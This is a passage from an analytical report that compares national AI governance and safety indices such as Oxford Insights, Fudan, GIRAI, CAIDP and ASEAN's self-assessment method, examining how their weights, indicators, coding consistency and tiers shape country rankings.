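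The index itself also changed. The 2025 edition has nine new indicators but only four more in total, so the team must have dropped or merged some old ones. Two of the new indicators use opinion surveys, one on trust in AI applications and the other on how people expect AI to affect their lives. Chinese respondents trust AI much more than American ones do. Each of these indicators makes up 1/80 of the total score, slightly more than the law indicator, so a 50-point Chinese lead on trust alone would matter as much as the reported American fall on legislation. Adding 26 countries also changed the averages the team uses to standardise its statistics.

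Nobody can say how much each change contributed without both years' data on a common set of indicators and countries. So the swap in rank is weak evidence that American AI governance became worse than China's in 2025, even though the repeal removed an important American safety measure.

### Oxford Insights and the small share of safety

The Government AI Readiness Index covers almost every country. Its 69 indicators fall into 14 dimensions and six pillars. Iida and colleagues publish a score for each pillar, so the pillar weights can be worked out. The following weights reproduce the totals of the United States, France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Saudi Arabia and Brazil to within a hundredth of a point.

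| Pillar | Weight | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 10% | A national vision for AI, resources, international cooperation |
| Governance | 15% | Principles, protection of rights, regulatory compliance |
| AI infrastructure | 25% | Computing power, technical infrastructure, data |
| Public sector adoption | 15% | Digital policy, online government services |
| Development and diffusion | 25% | Skills, the AI industry, use of AI across the economy |
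| Resilience | 10% | Social, economic and environmental effects; risks to safety and security |

AI safety falls mainly under resilience, which includes whether a government monitors and prepares for new risks to national safety and security. Some of it also falls under governance, through the protection of people's rights. Resilience makes up a tenth of the total score and also covers jobs and the environment, while infrastructure and the AI economy together make up half. A government that improved its resilience score by 20 points would gain only two points overall.

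In describing how countries deal with risk, Iida and colleagues note that Kenya is the only member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in sub-Saharan Africa. Kenya ranks 18th in the world for resilience but 68th overall. They report that 13 countries in the region promise in their strategies to monitor AI risks, while only four include a detailed method for assessing them.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) examines how prepared countries are for the risks of the most capable AI systems, and it uses different evidence from general AI indices. Alongside laws and strategies, it considers whether a country has a national safety institute or equivalent, a dedicated governance budget, a safety research programme and national reports on AI risk. A budget line helps to distinguish a working institution from one that exists only on paper.

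AGILE's legislation dimension gives points for a law but none for guidance that does the same job. In the Oxford Insights index, Iida and colleagues try not to favour either approach, because they accept that some governments will regulate by law and others will use voluntary programmes to reach similar goals. This suits countries such as Singapore and Japan, but it makes the governance score harder to interpret, since two countries with 80 points may have quite different arrangements.

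### Southeast Asia in the Oxford index

Singapore is seventh in the world. Five more Southeast Asian countries are in the top 50, and the remaining five are well behind.

| Country | World rank | Rank as first published | Governance | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 7 | 7 | 78.3 | 76.4 |
| Thailand | 34 | 32 | 70.4 | 37.4 |
| Malaysia | 38 | 37 | 78.5 | 38.3 |
| Philippines | 43 | 49 | 83.3 | 58.2 |
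| Vietnam | 45 | 57 | 88.1 | 43.3 |
| Indonesia | 46 | 42 | 61.3 | 58.3 |
| Brunei | 97 | 94 | 35.1 | 41.9 |
| Cambodia | 118 | 118 | 53.4 | 37.8 |
| Laos | 125 | 130 | 45.2 | 36.8 |
| Myanmar | 173 | 173 | 13.7 | 28.9 |
| Timor-Leste | 179 | 180 | 3.4 | 23.6 |

A country's overall rank is a poor guide to its rank for resilience, the part of the index about risk. Thailand is second in the region overall but eighth for resilience, slightly below Cambodia, because its high scores are for policy capacity and public services. Indonesia is sixth overall but second for resilience. Vietnam is first for governance, and Singapore is fourth, just behind Malaysia.

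*Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025), a newspaper report on the December 2025 release, gives the ranks as first published. Oxford Insights replaced that release in January 2026 because it contained incorrect scores. Vietnam rose 12 places in the correction and the Philippines rose six, while Indonesia fell four. The correction alone moved Indonesia from ahead of both countries to behind them.

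Most of the Philippines' 2.8-point gain came from the governance pillar, where its score rose from 70.8 to 83.3, adding about 1.9 points to its total. Three countries between 43rd and 46th place are now within 0.7 of a point of each other, so a minor revision could easily reorder them again. The January report still states that the Philippines rose seven places in a year, though the country's corrected rank implies a rise of 13.

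### Fudan's index and the Global South

The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University released its index in July 2026. The English summary, *Global AI Governance Index (2026)* (2026), gives the main results, and the full Chinese report, *全球人工智能治理指数（2026）* (2026), gives the method. The index covers 40 economies and 37 indicators under four equally weighted dimensions: capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability. The team thinks existing indices favour rich countries by concentrating on technical strength, and it gives equal importance to whether other countries can share in the benefits of AI.

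This leads to some unusual indicators. Under inclusiveness, the team measures how many languages a country's leading models support, the supply of models that anyone can download, and finance for digital infrastructure in the Global South. Sustainability includes renewable generating capacity and the number of AI patents. No separate indicator covers a country's laws on AI safety.

Fudan's index covers safety mainly through three of its seven responsibility indicators: recorded AI incidents, the development of governance tools, and Oxford Insights' governance score. Each counts for 1/24 of the total score, so together they make up an eighth, the same share that incidents alone have in AGILE. Both indices also overlap with Oxford's, and any error in Oxford's governance pillar carries over into Fudan's results.

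The United States is first with 77.5 points and China second with 71.4, and the team puts these two in a tier of their own. France (57.6), Canada (53.3), the United Kingdom (52.1), Germany (49.2), India (48.0) and Japan (45.2) form the next tier. The American lead comes from capability, where the United States scores 95.9. The top three are almost level on responsibility, with France at 79.7, China at 78.0 and the United States at 77.2. China is first for inclusiveness with 75.1, compared with 60.4 for the United States.

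The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance attributes China's high responsibility score partly to China being among the first countries to regulate generative AI. None of the seven indicators directly measures such regulation, though the score may well reflect it through Oxford's governance pillar. China's leading role in UN initiatives for developing countries and its research with scientists in those countries are more visible sources of the score.

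### Stanford's adjustable ranking

Stanford HAI's Global AI Vibrancy Tool measures the strength of a country's AI activity, with policy as one part. The latest edition is *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*. The 2024 launch announcement, *United States, China, and United Kingdom Lead the Global AI Ranking*, describes 36 countries, 42 indicators and eight pillars, including one for policy and governance and one for responsible AI. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) adds three sub-indices, one of which combines policy, governance and public engagement.

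The United States was first overall for 2023 by a wide margin, but an earlier version of the method paper, Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), puts the United Kingdom first for policy and governance. A panel of experts set the default weights, which users can change on Stanford HAI's *Global Vibrancy Tool* page. Users can also choose between absolute figures and per-capita figures, which help small countries such as Singapore. These options make the tool more transparent than a single fixed ranking, because users can see how much the order depends on what they choose to value. The tool is of limited use for AI safety because high public engagement can make up for weak policy within the same sub-index.

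The OECD (2026) has also launched an index that tracks national AI capabilities and progress on the OECD's recommendation on AI.

### The same country under different concepts

The table shows four countries' results in each index, with a separate column for Oxford's governance pillar. The AGILE column gives each country's type, and its rank where Zeng and colleagues state it in their findings.

| Country | *Global Index for AI Safety* (of 40) | AGILE 2025 (of 40) | Oxford Insights (of 195) | Oxford governance only (of 195) | Fudan (of 40) |
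|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 2, All-round Leader | 1 | 27 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 1, All-round Leader | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| India | 15 | Foundation Seeker | 27 | 76 | 7 |
| Ireland | 29 | Governance Shortfaller | 17 | 1 | Below 8 |

The United States leads the Oxford index because of its computing power and AI industry. If only governance counted, it would rank 27th, behind Vietnam and the Philippines, and China would rank 10th. China is also ahead of the United States in AGILE, but by a much smaller margin.

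Iida and colleagues believe their index understates China's position, eighth overall, because the Chinese government discloses little about its AI projects and outsiders have limited access to data on their use. China scores 49 for public sector adoption, while every other country in the top ten scores at least 68. If China's true score were 80, about the same as South Korea's, its total would rise by 4.6 points, making it second in the world. Missing evidence may therefore explain at least part of the difference between China's Oxford rank and its rank in the Chinese indices.

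India does best where size counts. The Fudan team uses national totals for several indicators, including research papers, renewable capacity and the number of people with AI skills, and India comes seventh. In Stanford's ranking for 2023 it was in the top five. Zeng and colleagues average national totals with figures relative to population or GDP for many of their statistics, which removes much of that advantage, and they class India as a Foundation Seeker. Its governance score in the Oxford index is 64, lower than Jamaica's or Ghana's. (India's 27th place overall is better than it looks beside the other columns, because Oxford includes countries such as Austria and Estonia that the safety index leaves out.)

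Ireland is the most puzzling case. Zeng and colleagues cite it as a country whose governance instruments lag behind its technology, while Iida and colleagues give it the highest governance score in the world, 94.6. Both teams set out to assess governance, so differences in concept can explain only part of the disagreement. AGILE's instruments pillar is largely a checklist of AI documents and bodies, while Oxford's governance pillar also covers how the public sector works and how well the regulatory environment supports compliance. Ireland may have a capable state but relatively few documents specifically about AI.

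## Indices scored by country experts

The Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI) ranks Ireland third of 135 countries. Ireland is first in the world for governance in the Oxford Insights index but a Governance Shortfaller in AGILE. The Global Center on AI Governance, the South African think tank behind GIRAI, hires a researcher for each country instead of having one team search for every country's laws. A local researcher can read regulations in the original language and may know whether an agency that exists on paper has any staff. The drawback is that 135 people have to interpret each question the same way.

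CAIDP, a Washington policy group, also works through a large international network. It sorts countries into five tiers by how closely their AI policies align with democratic values. The Portulans Institute describes such indices as "more qualitative or normative" than those built from weighted statistics.

### From a question to a score

The Global Center's team derived GIRAI's indicators from international commitments, including UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the OECD's AI principles, and checked the framework with civil society organisations that work on digital rights. One indicator is whether a government must disclose the algorithmic systems it uses, which only 18% of countries require. For each indicator, the country's researcher looks for a relevant law, policy or guideline, and for signs that someone is carrying it out, such as a budget, a monitoring system or an oversight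 body. Reviewers check the evidence, and the team turns it into scores out of 100.

The indicators belong to three pillars. AI Policy covers laws, policies and their implementation, while Civil Society Engagement covers the work of non-governmental groups. The third, Enabling Conditions, is much less specific to AI. It covers basic conditions such as the rule of law, labour rights, cybersecurity and access to information, according to *รู้จัก GIRAI….เมื่อโลกก้าวข้าม Responsible AI บนกระดาษ*, a Thai newspaper column on the index (Suntharanurak, 2026).

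Thailand's results suggest that this third pillar matters a good deal. According to Post Today (2026), a Thai news site, the country has 36.99 points overall but only 29.57 for AI Policy and 19.55 for Civil Society Engagement. If the total is a weighted average of the pillars, Enabling Conditions must have pulled it up. With equal weights, Thailand's score for that pillar would be

3 × 36.99 − 29.57 − 19.55 = 61.85

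Such conditions are reasonable to include because a right to challenge an AI decision is of little use without working courts. But they can let a country with sound general institutions score much higher than its AI policy alone would merit. For readers interested only in AI policy, the score for the AI policy pillar is more useful than the total.

### Results of the second edition

The Global Center released the second edition in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, Financial Nigeria reported. The evidence covers 1 November 2023 to 30 September 2025, so even the newest evidence was nine months old at release. The indicators fall into five dimensions. One is Trust and Safety, and the others cover labour and skills, inclusion and diversity, ethics and sustainability, and the use of AI in public services.

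The world average score is about 35. Countries in the Global North average 55 and those in the Global South 27. Africa has the lowest regional average, 22, and only six of the 39 African countries in the index score above the world average.

| Region | Highest scores |
|---|---|
| Europe | Norway 74.66, Italy 72.71, Ireland 71.39 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil 63.30, Chile 61.91, Uruguay 56.99 |
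| Oceania | Australia 56.40, New Zealand 45.81 |
| Asia | Japan 55.66, Kyrgyz Republic 51.64, South Korea 47.69 |
| Northern America | Canada 55.17, United States 53.34 |
| Africa | Nigeria 45.93, Egypt 41.26, Kenya 39.53 |

The ten highest-ranked countries are all European. France, the Netherlands, Germany, the United Kingdom, Slovenia, Latvia and Estonia follow the top three. Eight of the ten belong to the EU, whose AI Act and data protection law probably account for much of their lead. In the *Global Index for AI Safety*, which excluded the AI Act, Norway ranked 28th of 40 countries and Ireland 29th.

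The Global Center found that AI safety and security is one of the fastest-growing areas of policy, but that much of the new policy consists of technical safeguards. Suntharanurak explains that governments emphasise accuracy, cybersecurity and stable systems, and pay too little attention to surveillance, discrimination, harassment and decisions that people cannot contest. Only 49 countries (36%) have a framework on AI-enabled misinformation and violence. The February safety index counts general cybersecurity laws towards a country's score, although the Global Center considers this kind of policy incomplete.

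The researchers also found credible evidence that governments had misused AI in 35 countries. Local experts should be especially valuable here, because governments don't report their own abuses. However, the evidence depends on someone having exposed the abuse, so a count of known cases can make a repressive government look better than an open one. The documented African cases include Kenya and Ghana, two of the six African countries above the world average. Their governments may misuse AI more than others do, or journalists and campaigners there may have more freedom to report it.

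Post Today gives scores for nine Southeast Asian countries. The table sets them beside the scores for governance in the Oxford Insights index.

| Country | GIRAI score | Oxford governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 45.21 | 78.3 |
| Vietnam | 41.56 | 88.1 |
| Indonesia | 38.83 | 61.3 |
| Malaysia | 38.54 | 78.5 |
| Thailand | 36.99 | 70.4 |
| Philippines | 32.98 | 83.3 |
| Cambodia | 24.09 | 53.4 |
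| Laos | 14.45 | 45.2 |
| Myanmar | 11.71 | 13.7 |

Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar are the weakest of the nine countries in both indices, but the order of the other six differs. The Philippines is second for governance in the Oxford index but sixth in GIRAI, where it scores below the world average. Indonesia ranks higher in GIRAI than it does for governance in the Oxford index. The 0.29-point gap between Indonesia and Malaysia in GIRAI means very little, because a slightly stricter researcher could reverse their order.

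Singapore leads the region but can rank no higher than 40th in the world. Nigeria, with 45.93 points, is 38th according to Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress*, and both Nigeria and New Zealand score higher than Singapore.

Nigeria is a good example of what a local researcher can find. Media Rights Agenda reports that GIRAI credits the country with its 2025 AI strategy, a training programme for young people, a data protection act that forbids decisions about individuals based solely on automated processing, and a 2025 directive that adds safeguards for children's data. Someone searching from abroad for a Nigerian "AI law" could easily miss the act and the directive, although they protect people more than many AI strategies do.

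### Comparing the two editions

The first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI came out in 2024. It covered 138 countries and 19 thematic areas, using evidence from November 2021 to November 2023 (LIRNEasia, *The Global Index on Responsible AI*, 2024). *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024) grouped those areas into three dimensions. The second edition has five dimensions and three fewer countries, and it distinguishes more sharply between having a framework and implementing it.

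The Netherlands ranked first in the first edition (Global Center on AI Governance, 2024) and now ranks fifth, with 69.58 points. The framework changed in between, so the drop does not show that Dutch policy got worse, or even that four other countries improved faster.

Comparisons of single topics are safer. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Open Call* for developers to rebuild the index's website promised comparisons over time, and the 2026 release includes some. The average number of GIRAI topics that a country's frameworks cover rose from 2.5 to 4.7 in the Global South and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the Global North. The South's growth was larger in percentage terms (88% against 35%), but the absolute gap widened because the North added 2.9 topics per country and the South 2.2. Most of the South's frameworks are also non-binding (78%, against 42% in the North).

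Even these counts need some care. In 2024 the Global Center found 24 countries with government frameworks on gender and AI. In 2026 it found 55 and described 29 countries as newly addressing the subject, which would leave 26 from before, not 24. The difference is small and may come from corrections or a slightly different definition, but such changes in coding can look like changes in policy.

### The AI and Democratic Values Index

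CAIDP rated 30 countries in the first edition of its report in 2021 and 90 in the sixth in 2026. The sixth edition has 1,739 pages and 8,546 citations, about 95 per country. Marc Rotenberg, CAIDP's founder and executive director, presented the latest results in *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* (2026).

Reviewers score each country on twelve metrics, which fall into three groups:

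- four on whether the government has endorsed an international text: the OECD's AI principles, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and guidance on AI and privacy
- three on whether it has implemented one: the OECD principles, the Universal Declaration, and UNESCO's recommendation
- five on domestic practice: public participation in AI policy, access to policy documents, an independent AI agency, and algorithmic transparency, with participation appearing twice in Rotenberg's list

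According to Rotenberg, the reviewers rely on "objective, verifiable actions by national governments" and score each metric from legal texts and other primary sources. That works well for endorsements, because a government has either signed a treaty or not. Implementation is much harder to score. To decide whether a country has implemented the Universal Declaration, a 1948 text on human rights in general, a reviewer has to judge the country's courts, press and police. Two of the twelve metrics therefore concern a government's wider human rights record more than its AI policy.

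The results on these metrics place a country in one of five tiers.

| Tier | Alignment with democratic values | Countries in Rotenberg's summary |
|---|---|---|
| I | Highest | Canada, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland, United Kingdom |
| II | Strong | France, Germany and other leading European democracies |
| III | Moderate | United States, many Latin American and African countries |
| IV | Limited | Russia, China, India, many Middle Eastern countries |

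Tier V, the bottom tier, is for countries with the lowest alignment. A country that excludes civil society from AI policy cannot reach Tier I, however many points CAIDP gives it. AGILE's averages include no such condition. CAIDP's approach is better if public participation is indispensable, but it makes the reviewer's judgment on that one metric matter a great deal.

Canada is in Tier I even though it has no comprehensive AI law, as its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act did not pass. Rotenberg attributes the rating to existing strengths, including a directive on automated decisions in government and a privacy commissioner who has investigated Clearview AI and OpenAI. Those investigations are evidence of enforcement, which a checklist of AI laws would miss. Rotenberg also lists the failed bill among Canada's strengths, as work "in progress", which seems generous.

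The United States dropped to Tier III. Rotenberg blames the repeal of the Biden administration's executive order, the withdrawal from international commitments and a wider retreat from leadership. State laws, which AGILE does not count, may have prevented a larger fall. *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index* (Whitford, 2026) suggests this about what appears to be the same index.

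Endorsement metrics can also miss later changes in a country's policy. The United States signed the Council of Europe treaty in 2024 but, according to Rotenberg, has since stopped engaging with it. Its signature still stands, so a metric that records endorsement of the treaty would not reflect the change.

CAIDP contributed to the drafting of that treaty and campaigned for governments to sign it, so it is not a neutral observer. An advocacy group can reasonably score governments against the standards it advocates, and CAIDP is open about its standards. But a country with strong domestic protections could lose points for choosing not to join the treaty.

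CAIDP has also changed its metrics as new texts have appeared. For the 2022 assessment, it added UNESCO's recommendation and a resolution by privacy regulators on facial recognition, and a year later it added another resolution on generative AI. A government that took no action could therefore fall in the ranking. South Korea was one of CAIDP's five leading countries in 2025 but is not in Rotenberg's Tier I in 2026, even though Rotenberg lists its new AI law among major recent legislation.

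### Why China's results differ

China ranked third of 40 countries in the *Global Index for AI Safety*. It scored 43.58 points in GIRAI, which puts it between 41st and 52nd of 135, judging by other countries' published scores and ranks. CAIDP places it in Tier IV.

China earned its points in the safety index mainly for its institutions, rules, research and participation in international initiatives. None of these depends on whether citizens can influence AI policy or find out how the state uses AI.

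CAIDP's metrics include public participation, an independent agency, algorithmic transparency and the implementation of human rights. Rotenberg summarises a Chinese regulation of 2025 as "state control, content moderation, algorithmic transparency (limited)". An assessor who counts rules on AI would credit China for this regulation, while one who asks whether the rules protect people from the state could count parts of it against China. Rotenberg also does not name China among the signatories to the Council of Europe treaty.

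The most likely sources of China's lower score in GIRAI are the pillar on civil society, the items on access to information and labour rights, and the indicator on disclosing government algorithms. Any of these could separate a country with many AI rules from one where people can enforce their rights.

Both approaches are defensible, but they measure different things. CAIDP places both China and India in Tier IV, although their safety policies differ greatly. The safety index found an institution, a law and a framework in China and none of these in India. However, the safety index, which ranks China third, does not measure whether people harmed by AI systems can get redress.

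### Would another researcher give the same answer?

A local expert's knowledge improves a score only if experts in different countries use the same standard. One researcher might count a ministry's workshop as implementation, while another requires a budget and a responsible official. If only one researcher scores each country, readers can't tell whether a low score reflects weak governance or a strict researcher.

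The Global Center on AI Governance has several safeguards against inconsistent scoring. Its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) describes an open call that drew more than 1,000 applicants for posts as country researchers, country coordinators and global reviewers. The team trained about 150 country-level researchers in September 2025, with sessions on the indicators for gender, children's rights and disability. The reviewers are probably the most important safeguard, since someone who reads evidence from many countries is more likely to notice when one researcher is unusually lenient.

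However, the researchers' workload is heavy. The 2026 release reports more than 68,000 data points, or roughly 500 per country, while the annual report gives a total of over 100,000. Researchers began gathering evidence only in September 2025, the last month of the period under review, so they had to cover most of two years retrospectively.

CAIDP's main safeguards are its citations, which let readers check claims, and its large number of contributors (1,483 for the 2026 edition). Rotenberg says CAIDP trained the researchers in its own policy clinic. Shared training should make their answers more consistent, but it could also give them the same assumptions, in which case close agreement would not show that the answers were right.

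To measure consistency, a project can have two people code the same country without seeing each other's answers. The share of answers that match is a poor measure by itself, because some would match by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for this purpose, corrects for that:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the share of answers on which the two coders agree and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

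The correction matters most for indicators that few countries meet. Suppose two coders agree in 80% of countries on whether there is a framework for AI literacy. About 53% of countries have one, so coders who said yes at random at that rate would agree about half the time, and kappa is 0.60. Suppose they also agree in 80% of countries on whether governments must disclose their algorithms. Only 18% of countries require this, so random answers at that rate would match about 70% of the time, and kappa falls to 0.32, a much less reassuring result.

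Other projects show that such checks are feasible. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), an index of AI providers, includes agreement between raters among its tests of reliability. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) draws on a dataset to which more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts contribute. It covers 202 countries and territories, with about 21 experts for each. The experts do not all answer the same questions, but where several do, a project can estimate how strict each one is and adjust for it. Asking every researcher to score the same invented country also detects differences in strictness and takes fewer resources.

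The Kyrgyz Republic ranks second in Asia in GIRAI with 51.64 points, ahead of South Korea, Singapore and China, and would be a good first case for checking the index's scores. Its researcher may have found Kyrgyz and Russian documents that are missing from other indices, or may have applied the questions more generously than the researcher in Seoul. The Global Center planned to release all the evidence it collected as open data, so a third person could code both countries' documents without seeing the original scores. If the Kyrgyz Republic still scored higher than South Korea, local knowledge would be the better explanation.

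## Self-assessment: the ASEAN scoring method and UNESCO's questionnaire

Ministry officials can look up facts that even a local researcher often has to guess, such as whether the agency in charge of AI has a budget. Two assessments in Southeast Asia try to use this inside knowledge, though neither produces a ranking. ASEAN offers governments 40 questions and a scoring key so they can place themselves in tiers. UNESCO works with a government to complete a questionnaire, which leads to a report on that country.

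### Forty questions

The ASEAN method is an annex to the *ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap (2025–2030)*, a guide to what the region's governments could do about AI. Access Partnership, a technology policy consultancy, developed the method, which has four pillars of ten questions each.

| Pillar | One of its questions | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal governance structures and measures | "Is there a national AI body tasked with coordinating national AI priorities and goals?" | National AI policy; the body's mandate and budget |
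| 2. Human centricity and involvement | "Does the AI industry association have a responsible AI framework and/or guidelines?" | International agreements; human rights; human oversight |
| 3. Risks and operations management | "Do businesses in the private sector develop, deploy, and adopt AI solutions?" | Infrastructure; skilled workers; data protection; risk assessment |
| 4. Stakeholder interaction and communication | "Is there an AI industry association that oversees AI development?" | Civil society's part in policy; detection of bias; monitoring |

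A "yes" normally earns 3 points, the middle answer 1.5 and a "no" 0. Depending on the question, the middle answer usually means that a measure is on its way or that the evidence is inconclusive. One question reverses the scoring and gives a country 3 points if it has no data or privacy law that contradicts its efforts to promote AI. Read literally, this gives full marks to a country with no privacy law at all.

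Some of Access Partnership's questions are better than their equivalents in AGILE, which gives credit for a governance body whether or not it can act. Access Partnership asks whether a national AI body exists, then whether the responsible agency has a clear mandate, "bureaucratic legitimacy" and a budget. It also asks whether the national policy has objectives, milestones and assigned responsibilities. The consultancy considered judging effectiveness directly too subjective, so it chose facts that an assessor can check.

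Other questions have little to do with safety. Three of the 40 depend on the country having an AI industry association, although Access Partnership itself describes such associations as advocates for the industry's interests. Four of the ten questions in the risk pillar are about infrastructure, skilled workers, and the use of AI by government and business.

### From a score to a list of actions

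Each pillar has a maximum of 30 points and its own tier. Access Partnership doesn't weight the pillars or add up their scores, because it thinks weights could oversimplify how the parts of an AI policy interact. A country therefore gets four separate tiers, and can be Advanced in one pillar and Emerging in another. The descriptions below are for the first pillar.

| Tier | Points | Description | A recommended action |
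|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | 0–10 | "Basic governance frameworks exist", but foundations are missing | Develop a national AI strategy |
| Promising | 11–20 | "Major AI governance mechanisms and structures are established", but coordination is incomplete | Empower the national AI body to coordinate the government's work |
| Advanced | 21–30 | "Comprehensive governance frameworks and policies" that can adapt to new problems | Review and adapt the frameworks as AI changes |

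A country's points don't always match the description of its tier. A country with no AI policy and no AI body scores as Emerging, even though the description of that tier includes having basic frameworks.

The tiers are used to select actions. The Roadmap has 23 main ones for national governments: six for Emerging countries, seven for Promising and ten for Advanced. They come with suggested steps for the short, medium and long term, which governments can adapt. An Emerging country, for example, could contribute to a regional collection of case studies on the use of AI. It would first look for organisations willing to share their experience, then build a platform for the cases, and later keep the collection up to date. Access Partnership points out that this could raise the country's score on question 32, which is about whether officials, researchers, companies and civil society work together.

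These links make the method practical, since an official with a low mark can see what to do about it. But they also let a government raise its score by following the Roadmap's advice, even if doing so doesn't make AI in the country safer.

The second group of recommended actions doesn't match the second assessment pillar. The pillar covers principles such as human rights and human oversight, while the actions are about skills. If each group of actions is meant for the pillar with the same number, a government with no guidelines on human oversight would be told to build digital literacy.

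### Working the scores by hand

The arithmetic is simple enough to check on paper, and it gives some odd results. In the third pillar, nine of the ten questions allow half marks for inconclusive evidence. The exception is a question about university courses. Suppose an assessor can't establish the answer to any of the nine, and the universities teach nothing on AI:

9 × 1.5 + 0 = 13.5

The country is rated Promising, a tier whose description says that "risk management practices are in place" but not yet fully integrated, even though the assessor has not confirmed that any exist. Half marks make a lack of evidence look like partial progress, so it would be better to record these answers as unknown and report how many there are.

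The top tier has a similar problem. Suppose a country has the infrastructure, uses AI in government and business, and has enough skilled workers. Its universities teach responsible AI, the government runs a testbed where companies can try out AI systems, and there are measures to protect personal data. That is seven full marks:

7 × 3 = 21

This makes the country Advanced even if it scores zero on the other three questions. Two of those are about whether anyone in the country assesses AI risks and whether anyone acts to reduce them. Yet the tier's description includes "robust risk management frameworks".

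Every possible total is a multiple of 1.5, so one of them, 10.5, falls between Emerging (up to 10) and Promising (from 11). It is easy to reach in the first pillar. Consider a government that has a national AI policy (3 points) which aims for a positive effect on society (3), has no contradictory privacy law (3), and has announced a coordinating body (1.5), but scores nothing else. Access Partnership gives no rule for rounding. If the government rounds down, the list of actions tells it to write a strategy, which it already has, and to name a coordinating body, which it is about to do. If it rounds up, the list tells it to empower a body that does not exist yet. (The broader effects of cut-offs matter more for rankings that publish a single tier per country.)

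Question 11 is whether the country has signed an international agreement on AI ethics, principles or standards. One signature earns all 3 points, a tenth of the marks in the second pillar, and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is one of the examples that count. All 193 UNESCO member states approved the recommendation in 2021, according to UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025), and every Southeast Asian country is a member. Every ASEAN government therefore gets full marks on this question, so it can't distinguish between them.

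Many other questions are also worded generously. Twelve of the 40 ask whether "the public/private sector" has some safeguard, and accept companies' voluntary measures. A multinational's internal guidelines on explaining AI decisions could earn 3 points for a country whose government has done nothing on the subject. Some assessors could reasonably read the questions more strictly than others, so two countries with the same policies might get different scores.

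### Authors, money and status

The United States Agency for International Development (USAID) funded the Roadmap through Digital Frontiers, a project run by the contractor DAI. According to the disclaimer, DAI is responsible for the contents, which do not necessarily reflect the views of USAID or the US government.

The questions come from *Responsible AI in Southeast Asia* (Gonzalez, Kaul, Lee and colleagues, 2024), an earlier 18-month project that Access Partnership carried out with USAID, DAI and the ASEAN Secretariat. The team interviewed experts in the region, who said top-down approaches seldom succeed there. Gonzalez and colleagues also criticised some existing readiness frameworks as so complicated that governments need outside consultants to use them. Their own method is simpler, but Access Partnership offers in the Roadmap to guide governments through it, from defining the key terms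 to validating the data. Governments may well need that help, since the terms are loose. The consultancy also has an interest in its method being used, although it has made the method free to use worldwide as the Responsible AI Readiness Index (Access Partnership, 2024).

Sources differ on what ASEAN decided about the Roadmap. In *Special Address* (2025), a speech given in August 2025, ASEAN Secretary-General Kao said that digital ministers "approved" it that January, together with a guide to generative AI. The ministers welcomed the guide in ASEAN's *Joint Media Statement* (2025) on their January meeting, but did not mention the Roadmap there or in ASEAN's *Bangkok Digital Declaration* (2025), which they adopted at the same meeting. Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap 2025-2030 was adopted*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, dates the adoption to 5 March 2025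 but does not name the body that adopted it. ASEAN's website catalogues the Roadmap under the meeting of economic ministers, without a date.

The digital ministers probably approved the Roadmap in January 2025. The Secretary-General would know, and a press statement need not list everything a meeting approved. The March date may be when the document was published. The Roadmap is guidance, so it does not change any member's national law, and approving it did not commit a government to scoring itself.

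### The missing scores

Access Partnership published no country scores with the method, saying "the objective is not to rank or compare" ASEAN's members. But under a tentative schedule in the Roadmap, a partnership programme between ASEAN and USAID would score the members in 2025 and present the findings at a two-day workshop. An implementation plan would follow in 2026, and a preliminary report on each country, also drawing on UNESCO's assessments, in 2027.

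According to NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute, the American government dismantled USAID on 1 July 2025 and merged what was left into the State Department. The programme survived, and ASEAN (2026) reports that it will run until March 2029, with AI among its current and future priorities. But the contractor's description of the work, DAI's *Southeast Asia—U.S.–ASEAN Partnership Program*, gives examples on customs documents, minerals, cybersecurity and market access for American technology firms, and none on scoring AI readiness.

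No ASEAN government appears to have published a score from the method by late 2026. Some may have scored themselves in private, which would fit the method's purpose, or none may have done the scoring.

Other ASEAN work on "AI readiness" is easy to confuse with the Roadmap's. Vietnam Investment Review's *ASEAN unveils digital outlook, AI readiness research* reports on how students, teachers and parents use AI. In Vietnam, almost 90% of the students use generative AI, but only about a quarter have had formal training. A separate ASEAN project, whose report is on the website of BDE, a Thai government body, has its own readiness assessment tool. Neither contains answers to the Roadmap's 40 questions.

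The closest thing to a published result is *Responsible AI Readiness Index* (Guite, 2024), a presentation for the International Monetary Fund in which an Indian government economist applied Access Partnership's framework to 175 countries. For national AI laws and policies, 48% of the countries scored zero, while Malaysia, China and India each scored 16.5 points. Singapore scored 27 for skills.

These figures don't fit the ASEAN tiers, because Guite groups the questions differently. The highest scores in the four pillars are 18, 30, 27 and 45, which add up to 120, the maximum for 40 questions at 3 points each. So 18 is almost certainly the maximum for laws and policies, and Malaysia's 16.5 was 1.5 points short of it, half the value of one question. On the ASEAN scale, 16.5 would be an ordinary Promising score, and the United States, with 18, would not be Advanced either.

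Guite also worked from online documents and warns that policy and practice may differ. The exercise shows that one analyst can apply the questions to most of the world. But it turns a self-assessment into another index built from public records, without the inside knowledge that was supposed to be the method's advantage.

### UNESCO's country reports

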